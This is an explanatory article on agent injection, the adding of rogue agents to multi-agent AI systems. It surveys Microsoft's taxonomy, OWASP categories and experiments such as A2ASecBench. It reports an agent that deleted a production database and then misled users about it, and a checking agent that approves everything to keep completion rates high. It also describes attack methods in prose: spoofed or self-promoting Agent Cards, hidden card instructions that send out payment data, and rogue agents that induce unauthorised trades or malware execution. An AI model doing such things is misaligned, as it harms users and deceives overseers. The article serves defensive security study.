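# Agent injection: adding rogue agents to multi-agent AI systems

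## What is agent injection?

Agent injection is a security failure in which an attacker adds a malicious agent to an existing system of several AI agents that work together. The term comes from *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that Microsoft released on 24 April 2025. Pete Bryan led the work at Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The white paper gives two short hypothetical examples. In one, an attacker adds an agent that gives out forbidden data, and in the other, an attacker adds ten agents that swing a vote.

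### Agents and how they join a system

An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Given a question, a chatbot answers it, while an agent might also search a database, run a program on what it finds and email somebody the result. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, exchange messages or decide together. Bryan and colleagues sketch a multi-agent system that investigates security alerts. One agent follows intelligence about known threats, another analyses the affected computers, and a third examines malicious software. Together they rank incidents by priority for human analysts.

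Multi-agent systems differ in who directs the work. Many have an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that assigns tasks to the other agents. In others, agents of roughly equal rank try to reach a consensus, or agents from separate systems cooperate over a network. In a system with an orchestrator, an added agent has little influence until it receives work, but if the agents vote, it can influence the result as long as its vote is counted.

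In the simplest case, a developer lists the agents in the system's code, and the list stays fixed until somebody edits it. Other systems look up agents while running, often in an agent registry, which lists existing or approved agents with their identities, owners and abilities. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025, lets agents built by different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. Its basic document is the Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an agent normally publishes its card at a fixed location on its own web domain, but other software can also get the card from a registry or from settings a developer entered by hand. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* documentation mentions company catalogues, team catalogues and public marketplaces as possible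 registries, but the protocol did not define a standard interface for them, so each operator had to build its own.

An Agent Card is an agent's self-description. A2A is designed for agents that cannot see each other's tools, memory, underlying models or plans, and a routing agent reads the skills on the card to decide where to send work. Ghumare advises developers to treat the examples in the skills section more like product copy than documentation. An orchestrator choosing among unfamiliar agents therefore depends a good deal on what their owners chose to write.

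The usual checks on such an agent are authentication, which verifies who the agent is, and authorization, which decides what an identified agent may do. A payroll agent might prove its identity with a valid credential and still have no right to open customer records. The checks can also fail separately. If an attacker obtains a valid credential for a new agent, that agent passes authentication, and the damage then depends on what it is authorized to reach.

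### How Microsoft built the category

Bryan and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a system can fail and works out what each failure would cause. They interviewed outside practitioners who build agents and consulted research, security and product groups across Microsoft. They then examined existing systems by attacking them to induce failures and by reviewing code and threat models (structured accounts of who might attack a system and how). They also talked to researchers designing future agents and read existing research. The taxonomy therefore covers both existing systems and ones that people expected to build.

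Microsoft's description of the balance between those two has changed over time. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft put its internal red teaming first and presented the taxonomy as grounded in realistic failures. In June 2026, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the company called the original "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions are fair, because the evidence varied from entry to entry. The team ran an experiment on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in an agent's stored memory, but no comparable experiment on agent injection. In the memory poisoning experiment, one email put a malicious instruction into an email assistant's memory, and the assistant then forwarded internal correspondence to an outsider in 4 of 10 trials. The rate rose above 80% once the team told the assistant to consult its memory before replying.

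The taxonomy sorts failures as novel or existing, and as matters of security or safety. It classes agent injection as a novel security failure. "Novel" means that the failure is unique to agentic AI and has not been observed in generative AI systems without agents, not that somebody had recently seen it happen. A failure in the communication between agents is novel because a single chatbot has no such communication. Security failures expose data to people who should not have it (a loss of confidentiality), let somebody tamper with the system's behaviour (a loss of integrity) or stop the system working (a loss of availability). Safety failures harm users or society through the way the AI does its job, such as a bias that gives one group of users worse service.

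### The definition and its limits

Bryan and colleagues define agent injection as the "introduction of new malicious agents into an existing multi-agent system" by someone who means to do something malicious or to damage the system. The agent has to be new; if an attacker takes over an agent already in the system, the failure is agent compromise. Intent also matters, so an organisation that adds a badly designed agent of its own has not suffered agent injection.

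The definition does not require the other agents to trust the injected agent. It can operate under its own name, and the other agents may never evaluate it. Microsoft's definition of agent impersonation, where a malicious agent passes for an existing one, does include acceptance by the other agents. An injected agent needs some connection to the system's work, such as a task from the orchestrator, access to data or a place in a vote. Whoever configured the system may have granted that connection without a decision by any agent.

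Microsoft rates the impact of agent injection as the same as that of agent compromise. The attacker might route work around the agents or functions that serve as security controls. Data passing between agents might be open to theft or alteration. The attacker might also change the flow of messages so that the process ends in a different result, or make an agent perform a different action from the intended one. Bryan and colleagues attach six general effects:

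- The system pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want.
- The system keeps its original purpose, but the attacker also uses its ability to act.
- The system, or a person relying on it, makes a wrong decision.
- The system stops functioning or becomes too degraded to use.
- Users suffer harm.
- Users lose trust in the system or in the organisation behind it.

All six novel security failures in the taxonomy carry this same list, so it reveals little about injection in particular.

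Microsoft expects agent injection in multi-agent systems that give users direct and broad access to agents and also allow new agents to be added. Of these two conditions, only user access appears in the entry for agent compromise. The second condition excludes few systems, because Microsoft's own example involves planted code, and almost any system accepts a new agent from someone who can edit its code.

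### The planted agent

In Microsoft's data-release scenario, an attacker who has gained access to the code that defines a multi-agent system adds an agent to it, and the organisation deploys the altered code. The attacker then asks the system a specially crafted question as a user. The planted agent responds with data that this user should not have, which is a loss of confidentiality.

The attacker must first be able to change the system's code. Someone with that access could do a great deal of damage without adding an agent, for example by rewriting an existing agent's instructions. The advantage of planting an agent is that once the organisation has deployed it, the attacker no longer needs access to the code, only the ability to ask a particular question. Users who never ask that question may notice nothing. The attacker's need to ask it also explains why Microsoft lists broad user access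 among its risk conditions.

The scenario leaves out how the new agent gets the data. Either the system gives every agent wide access, or another agent passes the data along on request. In both cases, authorization fails in addition to the system admitting a rogue agent. A planted agent with no way to get sensitive records could not release them.

### The stuffed vote

In Microsoft's other scenario, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that makes decisions by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. This tilts the system heavily towards one outcome every time it runs, which damages its integrity. The attacker doesn't need to ask a special question, or even have user access once the agents are in place, so this example fits Microsoft's description of the systems at risk less well than the planted agent does.

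Bryan and colleagues do not specify the original system's size or voting rule, and the effect depends on both. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft. Suppose fifteen honest agents vote independently, each with a 0.3 probability of favouring the attacker's preferred outcome, and a simple majority decides. On average, 4.5 agents will favour the outcome, but it needs eight votes. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of eight or more is about 5%.

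If the attacker now adds ten rogue agents, there are 25 votes and a majority is 13, so the attacker needs only three honest votes. The attack fails only if zero, one or two honest agents support the attacker's outcome. These cases have probabilities of about 0.5%, 3.1% and 9.2%, or 12.7% in total, so the attack succeeds about 87% of the time.

Smaller numbers of rogue agents also have a considerable effect, because each added pair reduces the number of honest votes required by one:

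| Rogue agents added to 15 honest ones | Honest votes still needed | Chance that the attacker's outcome wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5% |
| 2 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 | 6 | 28% |
| 6 | 5 | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 3 | 87% |

If the system has nine or fewer honest agents, the ten rogue votes are a majority by themselves, so the attacker always wins. With fifteen honest agents, the attacker would need sixteen rogue agents to guarantee a win.

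The voting rule can matter as much as the number of rogue agents. If the same system required a two-thirds majority, the attacker would need 17 of 25 votes, including seven from honest agents, and the chance of success would be about 13% instead of 87%. If decisions had to be unanimous, the ten rogue agents could not force a decision, but any one of them could block every decision, causing a denial of service.

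### When honest agents vote alike

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the honest agents decide independently. At the opposite extreme, where all fifteen always vote the same way, the attack leaves the chance of the attacker's outcome winning at 30%. With probability 0.3 all fifteen favour that outcome, and it wins with or without the rogue votes. Otherwise all fifteen oppose it and outvote the ten rogue agents.

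Real systems probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the fifteen agents run on three different models, five on each. Agents on the same model always vote the same way, and the three groups vote independently. Without an attack, the outcome needs the votes of at least two groups, which happens about 22% of the time. With ten rogue votes added, one group is enough, and the probability rises to about 66%.

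Agents built on one model are likely to agree because they share the same training and so the same leanings. When they receive the same material, only their separate instructions and the randomness in how a model generates text can make their answers differ. If the model strongly favours a wrong answer, asking it again mostly produces that answer again. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured this tendency as a correlation between votes, where 0 means no connection and 1 means complete agreement, and found values between 0.53 and 0.97. It also gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a correlated group is equivalent to: N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. For fifteen agents, those correlations give between 1.8 and 1.03, so a panel of fifteen copies may carry about as much independent judgement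 as one or two agents.

Adding copies does not fix this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if agents vote independently, the variance of the group's result shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but if their votes stay positively correlated, it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ, where p is each agent's chance of being right and ρ is the correlation between votes.

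Running agents on different models only partly prevents them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents on different models judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time, typically because the agents had made mistakes over the same ambiguous or misleading evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.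 A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

None of these experiments included an attacker, and they used questions with a correct answer, whereas a consensus system may be settling a matter of judgement. They are still relevant to the 87% figure, which describes a panel whose members think independently. Many panels of AI agents will not fit that description. In a panel of near-copies, a minority of rogue votes changes less, but the panel was also a weaker safeguard to begin with. In the example, it reached the attacker's outcome 30% of the time without an attack.

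### How Microsoft ranks the risk

The 2025 taxonomy does not score likelihood or severity. The closest thing to a ranking came two weeks after its release, when Bryan named four more immediate challenges in an interview with the security news site Dark Reading (Lemos, 2025, *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*). These were agent compromise, memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions inside material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email) and human-in-the-loop bypass, where an attacker evades a person's approval or tricks the person into giving it. The list, which Bryan based on the team's research and its experience with agents then in development, did not include agent injection. Since Microsoft gives injection and compromise the same impact, the omission suggests that Bryan thought injection was less likely to come up soon, and is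 little evidence of how harmful it would be. Bryan also said that priorities depend on the agents a company uses.

Microsoft had a chance to revise that judgement when it released version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June 2026. It attributed the update to twelve months of red-team work against deployed agentic systems and to changes in the technology. Agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved from research into production. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, had spread very quickly, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. Software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to external tools, had 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025. The malicious plugins were real and not part of a test, but a plugin is a component that an agent uses, so adding one does not by itself add an agent to a multi-agent system.

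Version 2.0 has seven new categories:

- compromise of the supply chain of plugins, tools and prompt templates;
- hijacking of an agent's goal;
- escalation of trust between agents, where a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen;
- contamination of the context that builds up during a session;
- abuse of MCP and plugins;
- disclosure of a system's capabilities or architecture.

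Microsoft names injection among the original novel failures and announces no change to its entry.

The red team's findings largely support Bryan's earlier list. The testers exploited human-in-the-loop bypass most consistently. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination. Contaminating sessions was effective and hard to detect. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the testers getting a system to reveal how it worked, sometimes just by asking.

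Microsoft reports no case of agent injection among these findings, either from its own tests or from a real attack. It says the year's work confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, but doesn't identify which. Because its account summarizes recurring patterns, the omission could mean that the red team tried to add agents and failed, succeeded too rarely for a mention, or never tried.

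## How does it differ from agent impersonation and similar failures?

Agent impersonation is a form of agent injection. Bryan and colleagues define it as introducing a new malicious agent that "impersonates an existing agent" in a way that the other agents accept. In their hypothetical example, an attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has an agent with that name. When the workflow calls for "security_agent", the work goes to the new agent instead of the original.

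Both definitions require a new malicious agent, so every impersonation is also an injection, but many injections involve no impersonation. In Microsoft's other scenario, ten agents swing a vote through their number, so they could all have previously unused names.

### What counts as a borrowed identity

The "security_agent" example does not include how the system chooses between two agents with the same name. If the system stores its agents in a table indexed by name, the new entry might overwrite the old one, and the attacker would then receive all the work meant for the original agent. If the system uses the first match, the new agent would receive no work, and if it checks for duplicates, it would report an error. The attack's success can depend on an implementation detail that the developers never considered a security matter.

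The other agents can also accept an impostor without checking that it is genuine, because they send work to a name and the software delivers it to whichever agent has that name. If the original agent checked the others' work, the impostor can approve everything, and the logs will still show approvals from "security_agent".

Some similar deceptions don't count as agent impersonation. An attacker might add an "audit_agent" to a system that never had one, and the other agents might hand over records because the name sounds official. This is injection without impersonation, since there was no existing agent to imitate. If an attacker uses an ordinary script to send one forged message in an existing agent's name, neither label fits because no new agent has entered the system. If the other agents reject an impostor, the attacker has injected an agent but failed to impersonate one.

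### Can a special case do less harm?

Bryan and colleagues expect impersonation to have a lower impact than agent compromise. This seems odd, because they rate injection as equal to compromise, and impersonation is one kind of injection.

The ratings can be consistent if they describe averages. Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise causes 6 units of harm on average, and that half of all injections are impersonations, which average 4. If the other half average 8, injection as a whole also averages 6. But then injected agents that don't impersonate anyone must be more harmful, on average, than compromised ones. Bryan and colleagues do not argue for this, and it is hard to see why it would be true in general, because a compromised agent already has the credentials, stored memory and place in the workflow that a new agent has to acquire.

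A more likely explanation is that the entries describe different things. The entry for compromise lists kinds of impact, and the entry for injection refers back to it, so "the same" may mean only that the same kinds of things can go wrong. The impersonation entry does compare severity. The white paper doesn't explain why it rates impersonation lower, but a plausible reason is that an impostor gets whatever the other agents send to the borrowed name, while someone who takes over the real agent also gets its credentials and memory. The same reasoning applies to most injected agents, so it would also justify rating injection below compromise.

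The entries conflict more clearly over where each failure is likely. Bryan and colleagues list multi-agent systems in general for impersonation, but for injection they list only those with broad user access and openness to new agents. Since every impersonation counts as an injection, injection must be at least as likely as impersonation in any system, so the injection entry should cover every system that the impersonation entry does.

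### Compromise, provisioning and escalation

Agent compromise requires no new agent, so a list of the system's agents would look the same before and after the attack. The attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or gets it to run on a model that the attacker controls. In the white paper's example, an attacker uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to disregard its safeguards, to tell an agent to reject all future requests. The agent then refuses the next user's legitimate request.

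Prompt injection can compromise an agent by adding malicious instructions to the text that its model reads, while agent injection adds a rogue agent to the system. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security and found that 66% dealt mainly with weaknesses in how agents take in information, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. It also mentions "message injection" alongside impersonation as a threat to multi-agent systems. Evidence about message injection does not necessarily apply to agent injection, because an attacker can insert a message without adding an agent.

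In agent provisioning poisoning, the attacker corrupts the process that creates agents. Bryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds a step to this process. The step appends text to each new agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. The added text makes the agent perform certain actions only when a user's request contains a particular pattern. The organisation creates these agents intentionally, but each one has the attacker's instructions in its prompt.

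The definition also covers using the process to deploy a specifically malicious agent, in which case provisioning poisoning is a route to agent injection. Microsoft's planted agent, which entered through edited code, nearly fits both labels. Both would apply if the attacker had instead altered the deployment process to add the same agent. When an agent has only been planted, an organisation can delete it and close off the route by which it entered. After provisioning poisoning, the organisation has to check every agent that the corrupted process created, and new agents will have the same problem until it repairs the process.

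In inter-agent trust escalation, one of the categories Microsoft added in 2026, the orchestrator accepts a compromised agent's false claim about its identity or permissions without checking it independently. For example, a compromised travel-booking agent might tell the orchestrator that it is the finance agent and receive authority to approve a payment. Microsoft compares this to the "confused deputy" problem in conventional software, where a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. In a multi-agent system, a false claim in ordinary language can be enough to trick the orchestrator.

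Trust escalation resembles impersonation because the agent claims a false identity, but that agent was already part of the system. If an attacker adds a new agent that claims to be the finance agent, and the others believe it, that is impersonation. Adding a new agent that keeps its own name but exaggerates its permissions would be injection. It would exploit the same missing check, although Microsoft's description of trust escalation mentions only compromised agents.

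| Failure | Is there a new agent? | Does it borrow an identity? | What did the attacker need to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent injection | Yes | Not necessarily | A way to add an agent, such as access to the system's code |
| Agent impersonation | Yes | Yes | A way to add an agent under an identity that the others accept |
| Agent compromise | No | No | An existing agent's instructions or model |
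| Agent provisioning poisoning | Yes, often one that the organisation wanted | Not necessarily | The process that creates agents |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | No | Sometimes; it may only exaggerate its permissions | An agent already in the system |

These categories overlap partly because they describe different aspects of an attack. For example, provisioning poisoning is a route into the system, while agent flow manipulation, another category in the 2025 taxonomy, is an effect on the order of work. In the white paper's example of flow manipulation, a crafted prompt makes an agent end its output with "STOP", which the software treats as a command to finish early. The second "security_agent" also diverts the flow of work, so that attack arguably counts as flow manipulation too.

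An investigator may be unable to tell from the symptoms alone which failure has occurred. Suppose an agent responsible for checking results starts to approve everything. It could be an impostor or the original agent with new instructions, or there may be no attacker at all. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe a hypothetical checking agent that always accepts another agent's output because this keeps the task completion rate high. Deleting the agent would remove an impostor, but in the other two cases it would remove a check that the organisation needs.

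### How OWASP divides the same ground

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, released a list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), the launch announcement, includes Microsoft's Pete Bryan among the expert reviewers. Even so, none of the list's ten entries is called "agent injection", "agent impersonation" or "identity spoofing". OWASP covers these attacks under several broader entries.

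Impersonation fits best under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, describes this as a failure to protect messages between agents or to authenticate their senders. In its example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept it and send it messages about their shared work, which lets the attacker intercept or change privileged instructions. Under Microsoft's definitions, this would be both injection and impersonation. The OWASP entry is broader because it also covers an attacker who alters or replays messages between genuine agents.

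"Identity & Privilege Abuse" includes impersonation between agents through stored credentials or inherited roles. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant's powerful access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker sends a request to that agent, which uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. As in trust escalation, an agent uses authority it should not have. But here it holds a working credential, so an orchestrator that checked the credential might find nothing wrong.

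A malicious agent from an outside supplier could come under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", which covers external agents and Agent Cards that a system trusts without strong verification. The ten voters fit better under "Rogue Agents", whose short definition includes malicious agents that collude. An organisation that records incidents under OWASP's headings could therefore have its agent injection cases spread across different categories.

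Researchers also use the phrase "rogue agent registration". Taken literally, this is narrower than agent injection because it covers only agents added by entering them in a registry. Microsoft's planted agent enters through the system's code and might never appear in a registry.

OWASP's list provides little evidence that attackers have used impersonation in practice. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the ten risks the "lived experience" of early adopters, but the six for which they name an example do not include "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". According to the announcement, false messages misdirected whole groups of agents, but it does not identify a system or an incident. The fake agent in the slides is an illustration, with no named victim or date.

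### Two meanings of "rogue agent"

"Rogue agent" can mean either an agent that an attacker has added to a system or an organisation's own agent that has started to misbehave. OWASP's short definition, on a slide marked "Release Candidate", mentions "compromised or malicious agents", which could include both. But it also describes them as deviating from their intended goals, and the ten voters would not be deviating, since they vote exactly as their creator intended.

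OWASP's main example clearly fits the second meaning. Both the launch announcement and the slides cite an incident involving a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading responses about what it had done. No attacker had added the agent or told it to delete anything, so the case is good evidence that an organisation's own agent can cause serious damage, but not that agent injection occurs.

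OWASP's earlier guide to multi-agent systems seems to have been closer to the first meaning. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt took its treatment of rogue agents and exploited trust to cover deception by compromised agents or agents with false identities. They proposed a separate category for a legitimate agent that misleads other agents to improve its own results, for example by exaggerating its success so that nobody reverses its work. If their reading is right, the term's emphasis shifted within OWASP within months.

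The security news site SecurityWeek also used the second meaning when it described US government guidance in October 2026 as being about rogue agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

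A footnote gives actions caused by prompt injection, or by a backdoor deliberately planted in a model, as examples of instructed actions. By the same reasoning, an injected agent that follows its attacker's orders would not cause a control incident. It could still cause a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies treat as a separate category with some overlap. If the injected agent broke the operator's rules in a way that its attacker had not requested, both categories might apply.

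The two meanings are hardest to separate when an agent creates other agents. The agencies advise developers to restrict the channels that an agent could use to run a model without monitoring or to copy a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves). If a misbehaving agent used such a channel to start a copy of itself and connect it to the system, a new and possibly harmful agent would enter without any outside attacker. Microsoft's definition of agent injection requires malicious intent but does not specify whether an agent's own aims could count.

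## What happens when researchers add a malicious agent?

A malicious agent has to get into a system before it can influence the other agents, but researchers have tested how it influences them much more than how it gets in. In the experiments on added agents, the researchers put the rogue agent or its Agent Card in place themselves, so their success rates apply to an attacker who is already inside.

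### Getting admitted

The clearest account of how an outsider's agent might get in is a hypothetical example in *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025). An agent already in the system sends out a request to find an agent that can summarise emails. An attacker forges the reply, which leads the system to a malicious agent. This works only if the system accepts the reply without verifying who sent it. Chhabra and colleagues did not test the attack, so it is unclear how many real A2A systems would accept a forged reply.

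An attacker might also trick users into installing the rogue agent. In the talk *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Stav Cohen, a researcher at the security company Zenity, describes a way to do this by exploiting users' trust in language models and the models' tendency to make things up. Once the agent is installed, its card inserts a hidden prompt injection into the instructions of the agent that delegates work. According to Cohen, this allows data theft, phishing and denial of service. The talk's abstract gives no models, trial numbers or success rates.

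### Being chosen for the work

A rogue agent's card can mislead the orchestrator that reads it. For LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant on the company's SpiderLabs team built a small A2A system with four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies, and all three had cards with modest claims. The fourth, a rogue agent, had a card with the exaggerated claim that it could do everything well and a request that the orchestrator choose it every time. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the orchestrator identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent in its written reasoning but chose the rogue agent.

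LevelBlue shows only one run and does not name the model. The card also combined a boast with an instruction, so the test can't separate their effects. The consultant was mainly considering an attacker who had taken over an existing agent, but adding a new agent to the orchestrator's list would give the attacker the same opportunity.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested whether an agent could promote itself without giving the orchestrator any instructions. They added an altered copy of the genuine ticketing agent's card to the list of agents, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for 106 plane-ticket requests. When the copy repeated its description three times, the models chose it 89.6% of the time. But when the researchers made the agent's name three times longer, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time.

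The tone of the description also mattered. The models chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, but this comparison is unrealistic because few honest developers would describe their own agent negatively. In a fairer test with two descriptions of similar tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time on average. The experiment used only two models and one kind of task. If the effect holds more widely, it will be hard to police, because honest developers also have a reason to write flattering descriptions.

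A rogue agent may not need to be chosen for a task to steal a user's data. In March 2026, Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* described a simulated hotel-booking system whose orchestrator collected and stored agents' cards before any user made a request. One card had instructions hidden in its description. A user then submitted a booking with payment details, and the orchestrator's model received it together with all the stored cards. It sent the full booking to the attacker's address and then delegated the task as usual.

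The card therefore caused harm before the rogue agent received any work. The attack also required the orchestrator to have a tool that could send data to any web address. Keysight does not name the model or say how many trials it ran, and it published the demonstration to introduce a feature of its own security-testing product.

### A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of malicious agents in A2A systems. In its threat model, an attacker first publishes valid-looking cards to gain admission, then disrupts task scheduling, and finally exploits the moments when an agent fetches a file or a user's browser displays a result.

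The team adapted the A2A project's official sample code to travel, healthcare and finance. In each version, an orchestrator passed work to three remote agents, and all four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark has 100 test cases in each field for each of five attacks. It measures the sixth, capability cloaking, by its effect on 100 ordinary tasks in each field.

| Attack | What happens | Who attacks in the test | Success rate |
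|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Near-copies of a genuine card compete with it | Someone who can publish cards | 82–83% |
| Capability cloaking | An agent behaves differently from its card | A rogue agent | 100% |
| Cycle overflow | Agents pass work back and forth without finishing | A user | 100% |
| Half-open task flooding | Many tasks stall while waiting for input | A user | 100% |
| Agent-side request forgery | An agent fetches an internal resource for an outsider | A user | 100% |
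| Artifact-triggered script injection | An agent returns a document containing active code | A rogue agent | 100% |

Three of the five perfect scores came from user requests, with no rogue agent involved, so they don't measure agent injection. A rogue agent might also exploit the weaknesses they show.

The spoofing test is relevant to injection, but its success rate should be compared with chance. Each of five models saw one genuine card and ten near-copies, each with a single field changed, such as the name, web address or version number. The attack succeeded if the model failed to pick the genuine card. A model choosing at random would fail 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. The attack succeeded 82–83% of the time on average, so the models did slightly better than guessing.

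With fewer copies, the attack also succeeded about as often as it would by chance, or slightly more often. It succeeded 76% of the time with three copies (75% by chance), 87% with five (83% by chance) and 95% with seven (88% by chance). In a separate ranking test with ten copies, a copy ranked first 99% of the time.

These results are weak evidence that the copies were especially deceptive. A card with a different version number looks no less genuine than the original, so the models often had little basis for telling them apart. The results more strongly support the conclusion that an orchestrator can't establish an agent's identity by reading its description. An attacker who can publish ten cards for every genuine one will also get most of the work even if the orchestrator chooses at random.

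Capability cloaking comes closest to Microsoft's definition of agent injection. Li and colleagues put one agent with a harmless-looking card into an otherwise honest system. The agent invented all its answers and inflated the numbers in them. Although its instructions required it to label its output as fabricated, the system never identified the agent as a problem. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

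The fall in performance is more informative than the 100% success rate, which mostly confirms that a check was missing. The attack counted as successful if the system did not detect the rogue agent, and the sample code was a demonstration without strong monitoring. The script injection score is similarly limited, because an attack counted as successful once a document with a harmless marker reached the client agent, whether or not a browser would have run the code.

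Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on the Agent Network Protocol, another system through which agents find each other. Spoofing succeeded 98% of the time and cloaking 100% of the time. They could not run either test on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, because its agents do not discover one another. A system with a fixed list of agents avoids the discovery step that spoofing exploits.

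### Influencing agents from inside

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected a financial assistant to a malicious research assistant over A2A to show what a rogue agent can do once another agent starts a conversation with it. In the first demonstration, a user asked for market news, and the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant, which then asked a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.

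In the second demonstration, the research assistant slipped extra instructions into the exchange, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. Both times, the research assistant finished by returning the expected news, and an ordinary user would probably see only that final response. Unit 42 calls the technique "agent session smuggling". It works because A2A agents can remember a conversation and exchange several messages within one task, which lets a rogue agent adapt its requests to the answers it gets.

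Unit 42 reports two successful demonstrations but no success rate. It assumed the victim had already connected to the rogue agent and, for the share purchase, that the attacker knew which tools the financial assistant had. The purchase was possible only because the assistant could trade without the user's approval. Unit 42 considers the risk lower in systems where one administrator controls every agent.

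In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents obey dangerous commands from other agents. They hid malicious instructions in a document that one agent consulted. That agent passed a command to a second agent, which had access to a computer's command line and ran the attacker's malware. The current version of the paper reports that all 18 models tested were vulnerable, while an earlier version reported 82% of 17 models.

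By comparison, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable when a user gave the malicious instructions directly, and 15 were vulnerable when a single agent read them in a document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people or documents. However, the second agent's only job was to carry out instructions, and it received the command without the manipulative text that had surrounded it in the document. Either difference, rather than greater trust, could have made it more compliant.

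Whether the second agent ran the malicious command also depended on its tools. When the team gave three of the models only a tool for testing network connections, none of them ran the command after another agent passed it to them. All three ran it when the team replaced this tool with a file-search tool that could also run programs.

The first agent in this experiment was part of the system, not added to it, and it passed on an attacker's command after reading a poisoned document. An injected agent could send the same command, but the study does not show how it would get into a position to do so.

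Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, tested an outside agent more directly. The attacker's agent held a valid credential and sent the target tasks over A2A, trying to get it to install a program that could steal files. Han combined three agent programs with five Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and ran each of three versions of the attack 20 times on every combination. Of the 900 attempts, 27% succeeded. The model refused to carry out any of the malicious behaviour in 50% and stopped partway in 14%, and the agent software blocked the remaining 9%.

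Han's 27% and the 100% that Lupinacci and colleagues report are less contradictory than they look, because Han counted individual attempts, while Lupinacci's team called a model vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. A system that resists most attempts may still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 18 would be 1 − 0.73^18, or about 99.7%. Even with a 12% chance per attempt, it would be about 90%.

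The success rate depended strongly on the agent program. It was 12% for Hermes, which warned the model that the message came from an untrusted source, and 24% for OpenClaw, which noted only that the message had arrived over A2A. It was 45% for Claude Code, which added no label. Han designed the attacks to produce varied outcomes rather than to succeed as often as possible, so these figures are better for comparing the programs than for estimating the danger from a determined attacker.

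### Malicious voters and debaters

Experiments with disruptive agents differ from Microsoft's ten-voter scenario. *TAMAS*, a benchmark by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), covers four-agent systems in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The team tested ten models with 50 cases for each type of attack. Three types used malicious agents: one agent that gave wrong or nonsensical output, several that colluded, and two that contradicted each other. The researchers created them by altering the instructions of agents already in the system, which Microsoft calls agent compromise.

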